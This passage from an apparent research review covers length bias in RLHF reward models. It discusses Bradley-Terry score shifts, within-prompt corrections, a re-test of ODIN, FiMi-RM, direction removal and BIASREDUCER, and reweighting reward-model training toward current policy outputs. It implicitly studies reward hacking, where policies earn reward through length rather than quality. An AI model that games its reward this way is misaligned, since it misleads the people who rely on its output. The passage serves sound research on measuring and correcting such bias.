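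Score differences between prompts are also partly arbitrary, because adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores does not change the Bradley-Terry loss. These shifts can change the pooled trend, so Lamparth and colleagues recommend corrections that are unaffected by them. For instance, one could subtract each prompt's average score and average length before fitting the trend. This requires several responses per prompt, which GRPO and best-of-n already produce.

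ODIN and FiMi-RM also penalize correlations across batches that contain different prompts, so they could have the same problem. There is some evidence that FiMi-RM doesn't have it, because its accuracy became more even on pairs of answers to the same prompt.

### How much the re-test settles

The re-test used $\gamma = 1$ for every reward model, though Huang and colleagues meant users to adjust it. A lower value might have avoided the new bias against length in the Skywork models. It would have helped little on GSM8K, where the newer models' correlations were already near zero and most moved further from it.

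The effects on the chosen responses were small. With the trend subtracted, every win rate was within 2 points of 50%. Two reward models did significantly better and two did significantly worse. The only large change on GSM8K was a drop of 3.6 points with the AllenAI model. Direction removal did better. Four of the five reward models gained significantly on AlpacaEval, but only DeBERTa improved noticeably on GSM8K. The experiments by Hu and colleagues showed that the length-controlled win rate is an imprecise measure of quality.

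The AllenAI model shows why the correlation between reward and length is not enough to judge a correction. Removing the length direction moved the model's within-prompt correlation closer to zero, from −0.061 to −0.011, but the responses it chose got worse, winning only 46.2% of comparisons. Its slight preference for shorter answers may have been useful, or the removed direction may have encoded something besides length.

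Several researchers, including Lamparth and Fein, worked on both the re-test and the method that performed best in it, so an independent repetition would be valuable. The re-test also measured no unwanted features besides length, and it trained no policy. Best-of-64 sampling reaches only about 3.2 nats of KL divergence from the original model, and a policy trained with PPO or GRPO can move much further.

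### Retraining on what the policy now writes

A correction fitted before training can become outdated as the policy changes. Ackermann and colleagues instead updated the reward model during training, giving more weight to pairs of answers that the current policy would be likely to write. This suits cases where the policy's answers have become longer than most of those the annotators compared. It helps less when the data confound length with content, because reweighting the pairs does not remove the confound.

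Ackermann and colleagues' higher win rate on summaries does not show whether their retrained reward model rewarded length less, because longer summaries can also win more often. Testing this would require measuring the length of the current policy's responses, and the within-prompt correlation between length and reward, before and after each update.

Developers could also update a correction without new labels. *BIASREDUCER* chooses its edits from unlabeled responses, and with only 100 examples per subset it made the same choice as with the full set 89% of the time. Developers could therefore repeat this step on a small sample of the policy's latest responses. But the directions and strengths of the edits would still come from the original comparison data, so they might not fit answers much longer than those in the data.
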